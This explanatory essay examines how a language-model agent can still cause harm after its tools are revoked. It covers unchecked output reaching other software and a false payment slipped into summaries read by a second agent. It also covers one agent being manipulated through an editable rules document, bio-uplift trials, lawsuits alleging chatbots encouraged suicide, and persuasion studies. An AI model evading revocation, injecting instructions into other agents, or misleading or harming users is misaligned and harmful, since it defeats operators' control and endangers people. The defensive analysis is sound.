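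OpenAI's statements leave it unclear what happened to models that only answered in text. The July pause covered runs that could execute code or use internet tools, so text-only runs fell outside it. In the September sentence, "with tool-use" may apply only to inference, in which case OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of these models, with or without tools. Or it may apply to training and evaluation too. Either way, the sentence doesn't mention text-only inference, though "defined broadly" could extend the pause to uses that most people wouldn't call tool use. When OpenAI announced that work had resumed, it referred simply to "internal inference", which might mean the pause had covered more than inference with tools, or might just be shorthand.

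Even if text-only use did continue, that wouldn't mean OpenAI had judged it safe. Both pauses were responses to agents reaching systems they weren't supposed to reach, which gave OpenAI an urgent reason to cut off code execution and network access, whatever it thought about the risks of text.

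## Whether other software acts on the model's text

Suppose the finance office has revoked the purchasing agent's tools properly. The harness refuses every tool call, the bank has replaced its keys, and someone has cancelled the agent's scheduled transfers. The agent's text can no longer move money through the harness, but it could still do so through another program that reads the agent's answers and acts on them.

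### Programs that interpret the text

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has a list of ten risks for applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, describes what goes wrong when a program passes a model's output to other systems without checking or cleaning it first.

A browser follows instructions written into the text of a web page, such as an instruction to fetch an image or run a script. If the page that shows the purchasing agent's answers inserts them unchanged, the browser may follow instructions in the answers too, while the clerk thinks it is only displaying words. Similarly, if a script copies supplier names from the agent's answers into database commands, the database may carry out any part of an answer that looks like a command, using the script's permissions.

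In one of OWASP's scenarios, a general-purpose model writes replies for a chatbot through an extension (add-on software). The extension also has administrative functions meant for a second, more privileged model. Nobody checks the first model's replies before they reach the extension, and one reply causes the extension to shut down for maintenance. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that trusting a model's output in this way can give users indirect access to functions they shouldn't control. An agent could have the same indirect access after its tools are revoked.

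The remedy is to make programs treat the model's text as data. The web page can encode an answer so that the browser displays any instructions in it as ordinary characters. The script can send the database a fixed command with a blank for the supplier's name, so that whatever fills the blank is treated only as a name. More generally, OWASP advises treating the model like any other user, which means checking its output as if a stranger had typed it. OWASP is mostly concerned with attackers who steer the model through its prompt, but the checks work equally well against a misaligned model because they don't depend on why the text is there.

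Measures such as encoding don't help when the agent's text is in the right form but false. If a company's ordering system releases goods when it finds "order 1182 approved" in the chat log, encoding won't stop it from acting on a false approval, because the system was built to look for that phrase. The company has to make the system ignore approvals in the agent's text and look for one from a staff account instead.

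### Code that people copy and run

Suppose a clerk asks the agent for a short script to compare the month's invoices with the bank statement. The agent can't run the script, so the clerk pastes it into a terminal and runs it, perhaps without understanding every line. The script then runs with the clerk's permissions, which may cover files and systems the agent has just lost access to.

Such a script can do harm even if the model only made a mistake. Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under it and wait for people to install it on a model's advice.

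*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often an earlier generation of models named software packages that didn't exist. The researchers generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times, and 43% of the names came back every time. This consistency helps attackers find out in advance which names to register.

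The rates for leading models have changed little since 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named didn't exist, and the open model did about as well as the rest. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model which packages its code needed, while Churilov counted only names in the answers. Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented about 25% of the Python packages they named. Letting the models look up relevant information first reduced this to 11.5%.

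Churilov also found that about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If about 4% of the packages a model names are invented, and 1% of those later exist, roughly one name in 2,500 leads to a package that someone created after the model invented its name. This assumes that models mention the registered names about as often as the other invented ones. Many of the registered packages may be harmless, since researchers also reserve names to protect people. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

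For a finance office that runs a few scripts a month, then, invented packages are a small risk. Ordinary security flaws are much more common. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 380,800 programs that 32 models wrote without any agent tools. In each of the seven model families, the newest version produced more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. But every family still wrote some programs that worked and failed the security tests. One flaw that persisted in most models lets an attacker forge entries in a program's log, which could mislead an office that uses the log to trace odd payments.

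Coding agents can still write insecure code when they have tools to test it. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, with instructions that never mentioned security. The agents could build and run their programs, and between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks. The researchers picked difficult cases in which a vulnerability had already occurred, so these rates don't apply to generated code in general. Some of the researchers work for the team behind Qwen, one of the models they tested, though it finished in the middle of the group.

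People who run the code may not notice the flaws. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, describes a user study by Perry and colleagues in which programmers who had help from an AI wrote significantly less secure code, yet tended to be more confident that it was safe.

None of these studies tested models that were trying to cause harm. A misaligned model wouldn't need an invented package, since it could put harmful code in the script itself. A deliberate flaw could look just like the accidental ones that models often produce, so the company shouldn't rely on the clerk to spot it. The company can run the agent's scripts on a separate machine with no network connection and a copy of the data, and allow only packages from an approved list. A script that only compares two files will still work there.

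### Agents that read other agents

Code needs somebody to run it, but an agent with tools may act on another agent's text without a person involved. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tested a small group of agents for two weeks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had email accounts, unrestricted command-line access, and a chat server where they could write to people and to each other. The researchers were looking for examples of failure, so the cases show what can happen but not how often.

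In one case, an agent called Doug had worked out how to download research papers, and a researcher asked it to teach another agent, Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's computer had a different setup. Mira reported what had gone wrong, Doug suggested other methods, and one worked. The cooperation was useful in this case, but it shows that one agent can gain an ability from another through text alone.

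In a more worrying case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to adopt a set of rules stored in an online document that the researcher could keep editing. The researcher then added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. On one of these, Ash emailed another agent to try to get it to shut down. Ash also shared the document with a third agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

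Text between agents can also keep them working long after anyone needs them to. When a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages, the exchange lasted at least nine days. Flux set up a scheduled job to keep checking for new messages. If Ash had lost every tool except posting in the chat, its messages could still have kept Flux working.

Agents sometimes refuse harmful requests, and sometimes make each other safer. One agent refused to broadcast a message with hidden instructions for other agents, even though the researcher who asked claimed special privileges as a tester. In another case, an agent named Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher's requests seemed to be probing their files, and Mira said it would stop complying. But agreement between agents can be poor evidence. When a researcher claimed that someone had taken over their owner's accounts,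 Doug and Mira both checked by asking the owner through one of the accounts in question, and were reassured that they had reached the same conclusion.

All these agents had tools, including the ones that sent the messages. An agent without tools can't post in a chat itself, but the harness often passes its text to other agents automatically, by posting every answer to a shared channel or saving it in a shared folder. Operators won't find that connection in the list of tools, because the agent doesn't call a tool to use it.

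This is why revoking one agent's tools may change little in a group. Write *T*(*X*) for the set of actions that an agent or program *X* can take. Suppose that *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on are all the agents and programs that the text of agent *A* can reach, either directly or through others that pass it on. Then the most that *A* could bring about through software is

*E*(*A*) = *T*(*A*) ∪ *T*(*B*₁) ∪ *T*(*B*₂) ∪ …

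Revocation empties *T*(*A*) but does not change the other sets. If one of the readers can make payments, payments are still in *E*(*A*). *E*(*A*) is an upper limit because a reader may ignore the text or refuse to act on it, but whether it refuses depends on the reader's judgment.

### The second agent that can pay

Suppose the company also has a payment agent. Every evening, the purchasing agent writes a summary of the day's approved invoices, its harness saves the summary in a shared folder, and the payment agent pays the invoices listed there. The operators revoke all the purchasing agent's tools. The next day, a clerk pastes some new invoices into the chat and asks which ones match their orders. That evening's summary includes an extra line for €48,000 to an unknown supplier. The harness saves the summary as usual, and the payment agent pays the supplier.

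The operators stopped the purchasing agent only from making payments directly, though they thought they had stopped it from making them at all. It can still write text that the payment agent acts on. The payment agent has its own account at the bank and is not a sub-agent with inherited permissions, so revoking everything the purchasing agent delegated wouldn't affect it. To prevent these payments, the operators have to deal with each route by which the purchasing agent's text reaches something that can act.

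| Where the text goes | What can happen after revocation | What the company has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The daily summary | The payment agent pays what it lists | Stop the harness saving it, or stop the payment agent reading it |
| Reports by other agents | A reporting agent repeats the false invoice, and the payment agent trusts the report | Keep the purchasing agent's text out of the reports too |
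| The chat log | The ordering system finds an approval and releases goods | Accept approvals only from staff accounts |
| The chat page | The browser acts on instructions in an answer | Encode every answer as plain text |
| Old summaries and records | The payment agent uses bank details that the purchasing agent changed last week | Check or withdraw what it wrote before revocation |

Cutting the first connection would have prevented this payment, but the company may need the summaries. It could instead let the payment agent read them but not treat them as authorization to pay. The payment agent's harness would pay an invoice only if it matched an order in the company's records, and would take the account number from those records, not from the summary. A false line in the summary would then fail the check. This works only if the records are accurate, and the purchasing agent used to be able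 to change them, so someone would first have to restore the bank details from a copy made before the trouble began or confirm them with the suppliers.

Telling the payment agent to distrust the summary would be weaker, since it might still decide that this particular invoice was an exception.

### Finding every reader

To be sure that revocation stops payments, the operators have to map where the agent's text goes:

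1. They list every place where the harness sends or stores the text, including logs, shared folders, memory and backups.
2. For each place, they list the programs, agents and people that read it.
3. For each reader, they write down what it can do because of what it reads, and whose permissions it uses.
4. They follow what that reader writes in the same way, until they have covered everything that could pass the text on.
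5. They repeat the exercise for text the agent wrote while it still had its tools.

Access records will supply much of this, but they may show that a program opened a folder without showing what it did with the contents. The operators can also put a harmless, unusual phrase in the agent's output and search for it elsewhere, much as Anthropic's staff marked the Slack thread that contained their test prompt. Finding the phrase in the payment agent's conversation would reveal a connection, but there may be one even if the phrase doesn't appear, because a script might run only at the end of the month, or another agent might have summarised the text in different words.

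A company with many agents may never finish such a map. It would be easier to move the revoked agent to a separate chat window, store its answers where no other program has permission to read them, and then restore only the connections the operators understand. The ordering system and the payment agent would immediately lose access to all of the agent's answers, including those they had good reason to read, and somebody would have to enter those by hand. If that person simply copies the agent's summary into the shared folder each evening, the payment agent will read it as before.

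## What harmful text can do without any tool

Suppose the company moves the purchasing agent to a separate chat window, where only people can read its answers. The text can still do harm if a reader uses it to hurt someone else or if the conversation harms the reader. Neither kind of harm requires tools, so revoking them does little to reduce the risk.

The agent could help a dishonest clerk write a false invoice. Researchers have paid much more attention to help with chemical and biological weapons, where a single success could kill a great many people. They try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find provides very little uplift.

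### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial isn't known to cause disease.

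Each task came with a goal but no instructions. Participants had to work out a method, pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and do the work by hand without anyone's help. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

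Only nine people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers had decided in advance to judge the models mainly by that number.

| Result | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

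Chance could easily explain the difference in the first row. The difference in the last row is harder to explain by chance (p = 0.025), but it covers only one of several tasks and excludes everyone who gave up or missed too many sessions.

The models seemed to help people get further before they failed. The AI group had a higher success rate than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort. If half of novices could do a task without AI, for example, 70% could do it with AI. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which covers everything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

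The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which is one reason they didn't help more. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or how to recognise healthy cells, better than text can. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells. This is mildly reassuring about a model that can only write, because some skills are hard to teach in writing. However, most of the AI group also sent the models photographs of their work and got advice on them.

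### Why the trial doesn't settle the matter

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

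The models have also changed since the trial. Participants mostly used systems from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

A trial of novices also can't show how much a model helps experts. A trained biologist can spot a wrong DNA sequence and ask a better question, while a novice may follow the advice and lose a week. But the trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain their own materials, and never had to combine their separate tasks into one project.

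### Anthropic's thresholds for newer models

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it with catastrophic results. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapons and teams with substantial resources.

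Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to describe a model that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under the new wording, the model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold, because a model could speed up a competent team a good deal without replacing its best scientist.

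*CB Threat Models* records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too. It was less worried about Claude Sonnet 5, which it thought, with some uncertainty, gave limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons.

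Whether Mythos 5 reached CB-2 was the closest call so far. Anthropic judged that it did not, but described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the company's report on the model. Anthropic also thinks that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, so a model below CB-2 can still be a serious danger.

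None of this contradicts the laboratory trial, which tested older models on less skilled people. Anthropic bases its judgments on evaluations of what its models can do, but the trial gives some reason to think that good results on written tests overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory. The company also has mixed incentives, since a higher rating can require more expensive safeguards but also advertises the model as powerful.

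Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic relies heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May 2026. Tests that take experts weeks are hard to repeat for every release, so the judgments may become less reliable as releases come faster.

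The most plausible reading is that the models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help, and that the strongest models of 2026, without restrictions, could give skilled people considerably more. Most of that help is advice, which a model can still give without tools. Revoking tools removes some of the help. Hong and colleagues caution that their figures may not apply to models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. Without such tools, a user has to do everything by hand, as the participants in the trial did. About one in twenty of the participants with AI help finished the core tasks.

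### Refusals and classifiers

Developers have two main safeguards against dangerous answers, and both work on text. The first is training the model to refuse certain requests. The purchasing agent would still refuse to help with a weapon after losing its tools, but refusals sometimes fail, and a misaligned model might not refuse.

Developers also filter the text with classifiers. An input classifier checks the user's request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and cuts it off if it looks dangerous. Classifiers can block a dangerous answer even when the model doesn't refuse to give it. Determined users sometimes get past both safeguards.

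Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5. Participants in the laboratory trial used the models without classifiers, so their results show what the models could contribute, rather than what a member of the public would have got from them. Classifiers would presumably have reduced the uplift, but nobody measured by how much.

Classifiers are hard to use widely because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that people send a model 10 million requests a day and 10 of them are attempts to make a weapon. A classifier that catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000 will stop 9 of the 10, along with about 10,000 questions from students, doctors and other people with good reasons to ask. The developer could make the classifier more lenient to block fewer harmless requests, but it would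 then miss more dangerous ones. Most developers would accept the wrongly blocked requests when the topic is weapons, where one missed request could be a disaster, but not for every topic on which a model might give harmful advice.

If the developer hosts the purchasing agent's model, the developer's classifiers will probably keep running after the company revokes the tools. But they are designed to detect text about weapons, so they would be unlikely to flag a false invoice or a leaked account number. The company would need its own filter for those. If the company runs its own copy of an open model, it has only the classifiers it installs itself.

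### Lawsuits over deaths

In the most serious claims of harm to readers, families say a relative died after long conversations with a chatbot. They mainly complain about what the chatbots wrote, and nearly everything they describe could have happened without tools.

Megan Garcia brought one of the first such cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Garcia alleged that the company had failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship between her son and a chatbot, that the relationship led him to withdraw from his family, and that the service didn't respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

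In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to "a mediated settlement in principle", which still needed the court's approval (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). The defendants, who included Google, also settled four other cases. Nobody disclosed the terms. By October, Character.AI had entered bankruptcy, and *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described Garcia's suit as settled. Because of the settlement, no court will decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

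*Raine v. OpenAI* is still undecided. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 after he died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and encouraged him. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused his death and blames his misuse of the product, since its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. It accuses the parents of quoting the conversations selectively. The logs cited in its answer to the lawsuit are sealed, so outsiders can't check either account.

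On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined the Raine case with 11 others for joint handling, over the objection of Adam's father, and put all 12 on hold until a trial judge was assigned (*Order Re*, 2026). In August, the new judge approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families were still fighting in court when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December. These rulings cover how the court will run the cases, not what caused any of the deaths.

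The number of suits keeps growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many complaints make a pattern more plausible, but their number also reflects publicity and shared lawyers. The eight states, for example, used the same outside counsel and much of the same wording.

In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Two suits allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one suit because the other was already under way in state court. The judge refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He noted that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death is a different question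 from whether it caused Soelberg's.

### What is known about cause

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The plaintiffs' petition in the San Francisco Superior Court cases cites OpenAI's claim of over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. With 700 million users, those percentages equal about 1,050,000 and 490,000 people a week. Because the percentages are so small, a slightly different definition of a sign could add or remove a great many people.

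OpenAI has estimated how often people in crisis use ChatGPT, but not how often ChatGPT causes a crisis. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and it may help some of them. With so many users, some would die by suicide in any given week even if the chatbot had no effect on them. To find out whether chatbots raise the risk, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use them. They can't ethically run a trial that exposes suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide, so they rely on weaker comparisons.

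A full chat log can show what a chatbot wrote to someone, and perhaps that they took its advice, but not what they would have done without it. This is the main dispute in the Raine case, where OpenAI points to troubles that began years before Adam Raine used ChatGPT. Those troubles don't rule out the chatbot contributing to the harm, because someone already at risk may be more easily harmed by what it writes.

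The link between text and harm is easier to trace in a suit filed in October 2026 over the death of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT wrote her a day-by-day schedule for stopping her anti-seizure drug in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. Her neurologist told *The New York Times* that he wouldn't have considered reducing the drug. The medical examiner attributed her death to her epilepsy, and according to the complaint, the level of the drug in her body was far below the usual range. Following such a schedule could plausibly have endangered her. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the court would still have to decide whether she would have stopped the drug anyway.

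Some of the alleged harm would be very hard for a classifier to recognise. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, say that over three months ChatGPT steered him from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius towards nihilism, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They also say that police investigators identified long, personalised philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor. These claims have not been tested in court. A discussion of Stoicism looks harmless one message at a time, and blocking the subject would deprive many students of useful tutoring.

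Other messages should have been easier to catch. The family says that Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted his parents. A model with no tools can't alert anyone. The developer can build alerts into the software around the model, but operators who cut off every outside connection should check that they haven't blocked those alerts too.

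The plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases blame several features of ChatGPT's design, including its memory of personal details, its human-like manner, its tendency to agree with users and the way it keeps conversations going. Of these, only the memory resembles a tool that operators could withdraw. Clearing it between conversations might weaken a user's attachment, but the model would still agree too readily. Character.AI went further in late 2025, announcing that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. If the company can tell how old its users are, this keeps the text away from the readers most at risk.

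### When revocation helps

Revoking an agent's tools helps least against a user who wants dangerous text, because the user can still ask the agent for it. A refusal or a classifier may stop that user, or the developer may close the account.

Containing the agent helps more against prompt injection. For example, an attacker could use the purchasing agent to give a clerk false advice about storing a chemical the company buys, and the clerk would have no reason to suspect it. Removing the email tool and clearing the conversation help here, as they do with false payments. Someone who only wants to know how to make a weapon doesn't need to attack the company's agent, because they can ask any public chatbot.

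Revoking tools helps little when the fault is in the model. A model that gives bad medical advice or agrees with a user's delusions will do the same without tools. A misaligned model might even volunteer dangerous information, and a classifier would then be a better defence than the model's own refusals. To remove the fault, the developer has to retrain or replace the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in Wan's case, from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after she died. OpenAI says that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent help.

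## How far generated text changes what people believe and do

A false claim that a supplier has changed banks does harm only if a reader believes it and acts on it. A clerk who reads the claim might believe that a €48,000 invoice is genuine, take a small immediate step such as marking it urgent, or pay it without phoning the supplier, which would break company rules and put their job at some risk. Researchers have studied changes in opinion a great deal, small actions somewhat, and actions against a reader's own interest or duty hardly at all.

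### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved about 9 percentage points towards the model's position. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message it had written.

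To see what such a figure means, suppose two groups start with an average agreement of 40. One group chats about something unrelated and ends at 41, while the other talks to the persuasive model and ends at 51. The effect is 51 − 41 = 10 percentage points. That doesn't mean the model changed the minds of one person in ten, or that it has a 10% chance of persuading any particular person. Very different patterns produce the same average:

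| What the conversation does to 100 people | Average effect | People who move up by 20 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Moves everyone up by 10 points | 10 points | 0 |
| Moves 20 people up by 50 and has no effect on 80 | 10 points | 20 |
| Moves 60 up by 20 and 20 down by 10, and has no effect on 20 | 10 points | 60 |

The purchasing agent has to persuade one clerk, who could fall anywhere in these patterns. A shift in opinion also matters only if it leads the clerk to pay. A ten-point shift might be enough for a clerk who was already nearly convinced, but it would make no difference to one who thought the invoice was a fraud.

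When the outcome is a yes or no, the effect is the share of people the conversation led to act minus the share it put off. If 30% of people sign a petition without the conversation and 50% sign after it, at least 20 people in 100 signed because of it, but the number could be 25 if it also put off 5 others. None of these trials therefore gives the chance that a single conversation manipulates someone, which is necessary for calculations about repeated attempts.

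### What made the models more persuasive

In the 2025 experiments, giving the model personal information about participants so that it could tailor its arguments to them made it less than half a point more persuasive on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add more, about 1.6 points. The difference was larger still, at 3.5 points, between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after their initial training.

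Inexpensive methods also made small models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o.

The most effective of eight instructions was to give facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. But with this instruction, fact-checking software rated only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

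The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model pressed for more facts may run out of true ones. So a purchasing agent could give the finance staff a lot of wrong information while arguing its case, even if it wasn't trying to lie.

### Models against skilled persuaders

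A model that moves people by 9 points might still be no more persuasive than a good human advocate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by randomly assigning people to a text conversation with either a model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except the random laypeople, who could earn a £10 bonus. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

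| Persuader | Background | Average effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | No preparation | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median) | 6.9 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | Best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition | 8.3 points |
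| 43 of the same debaters | Coached for eight hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI models | Told to argue with information | About 13 points |

No individual human was more persuasive than the models were on average, once the researchers allowed for chance. Among people who began on the other side of an issue, 48% of those who talked to a model switched to its side, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

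The models' advantage seems to come mostly from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words a reply with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

A company could put the same limits on the purchasing agent's chat. In the trial, these limits cut the models' effect by about 4 points out of 14, which is useful for such a simple measure. However, the agent would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

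The volume of claims also makes checking harder. If a clerk needs three minutes to check each of 37 claims, verifying one conversation takes nearly two hours. Participants in the trial, working unaided, were about as likely to suspect a persuader of making things up whether few or many of its claims were inaccurate. The clerk has the advantage of company records to check against, if there is time to use them.

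### Conspiracy beliefs

AI-generated text can also change strongly held beliefs. In 2024, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that personalised conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. This was surprising because many had thought that such beliefs meet needs other than accuracy, so evidence would do little to change them.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a later set of experiments, investigated the reason. The effect persisted when researchers told participants that the AI was trying to persuade them, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with one tailored message. It weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts and evidence. Disclosure is therefore a weak safeguard here, because staff who know that the purchasing agent is trying to get its tools back may still find its reasons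 convincing.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) that models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. But large changes of belief were more common when the AI argued against a conspiracy than for one, and later corrections reversed the false beliefs. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting them, though this instruction, like any rule in a prompt, works only if the model follows it.

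### Petitions, donations and books

Conversations with AI models can lead people to act, which a change of opinion doesn't necessarily do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults talked to models that asked them to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The signing rate was 12.8 percentage points higher in one study and 19.7 points higher in another than among people who had discussed something neutral.

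Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the AI's effect on people's opinions had almost no correlation with its effect on whether they signed (r = 0.05). Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who did. The purchasing agent might likewise find it easier to hurry a clerk who already believes an invoice is genuine than to convince one who doubts it.

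The 2026 comparison with human persuaders included a test with real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a UK firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to Claude gave 21p more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7p more.

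That makes the model more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference between the two effects is estimated more precisely, at about 15p (95% interval 11p to 18p). Most of it came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude.

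Participants may already want to sign a petition or give to charity. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) came closer to testing a conflict of interest in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book through either a search engine or an AI agent. With the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, slightly more than the 20% expected if sponsorship had no effect. When an AI agent promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

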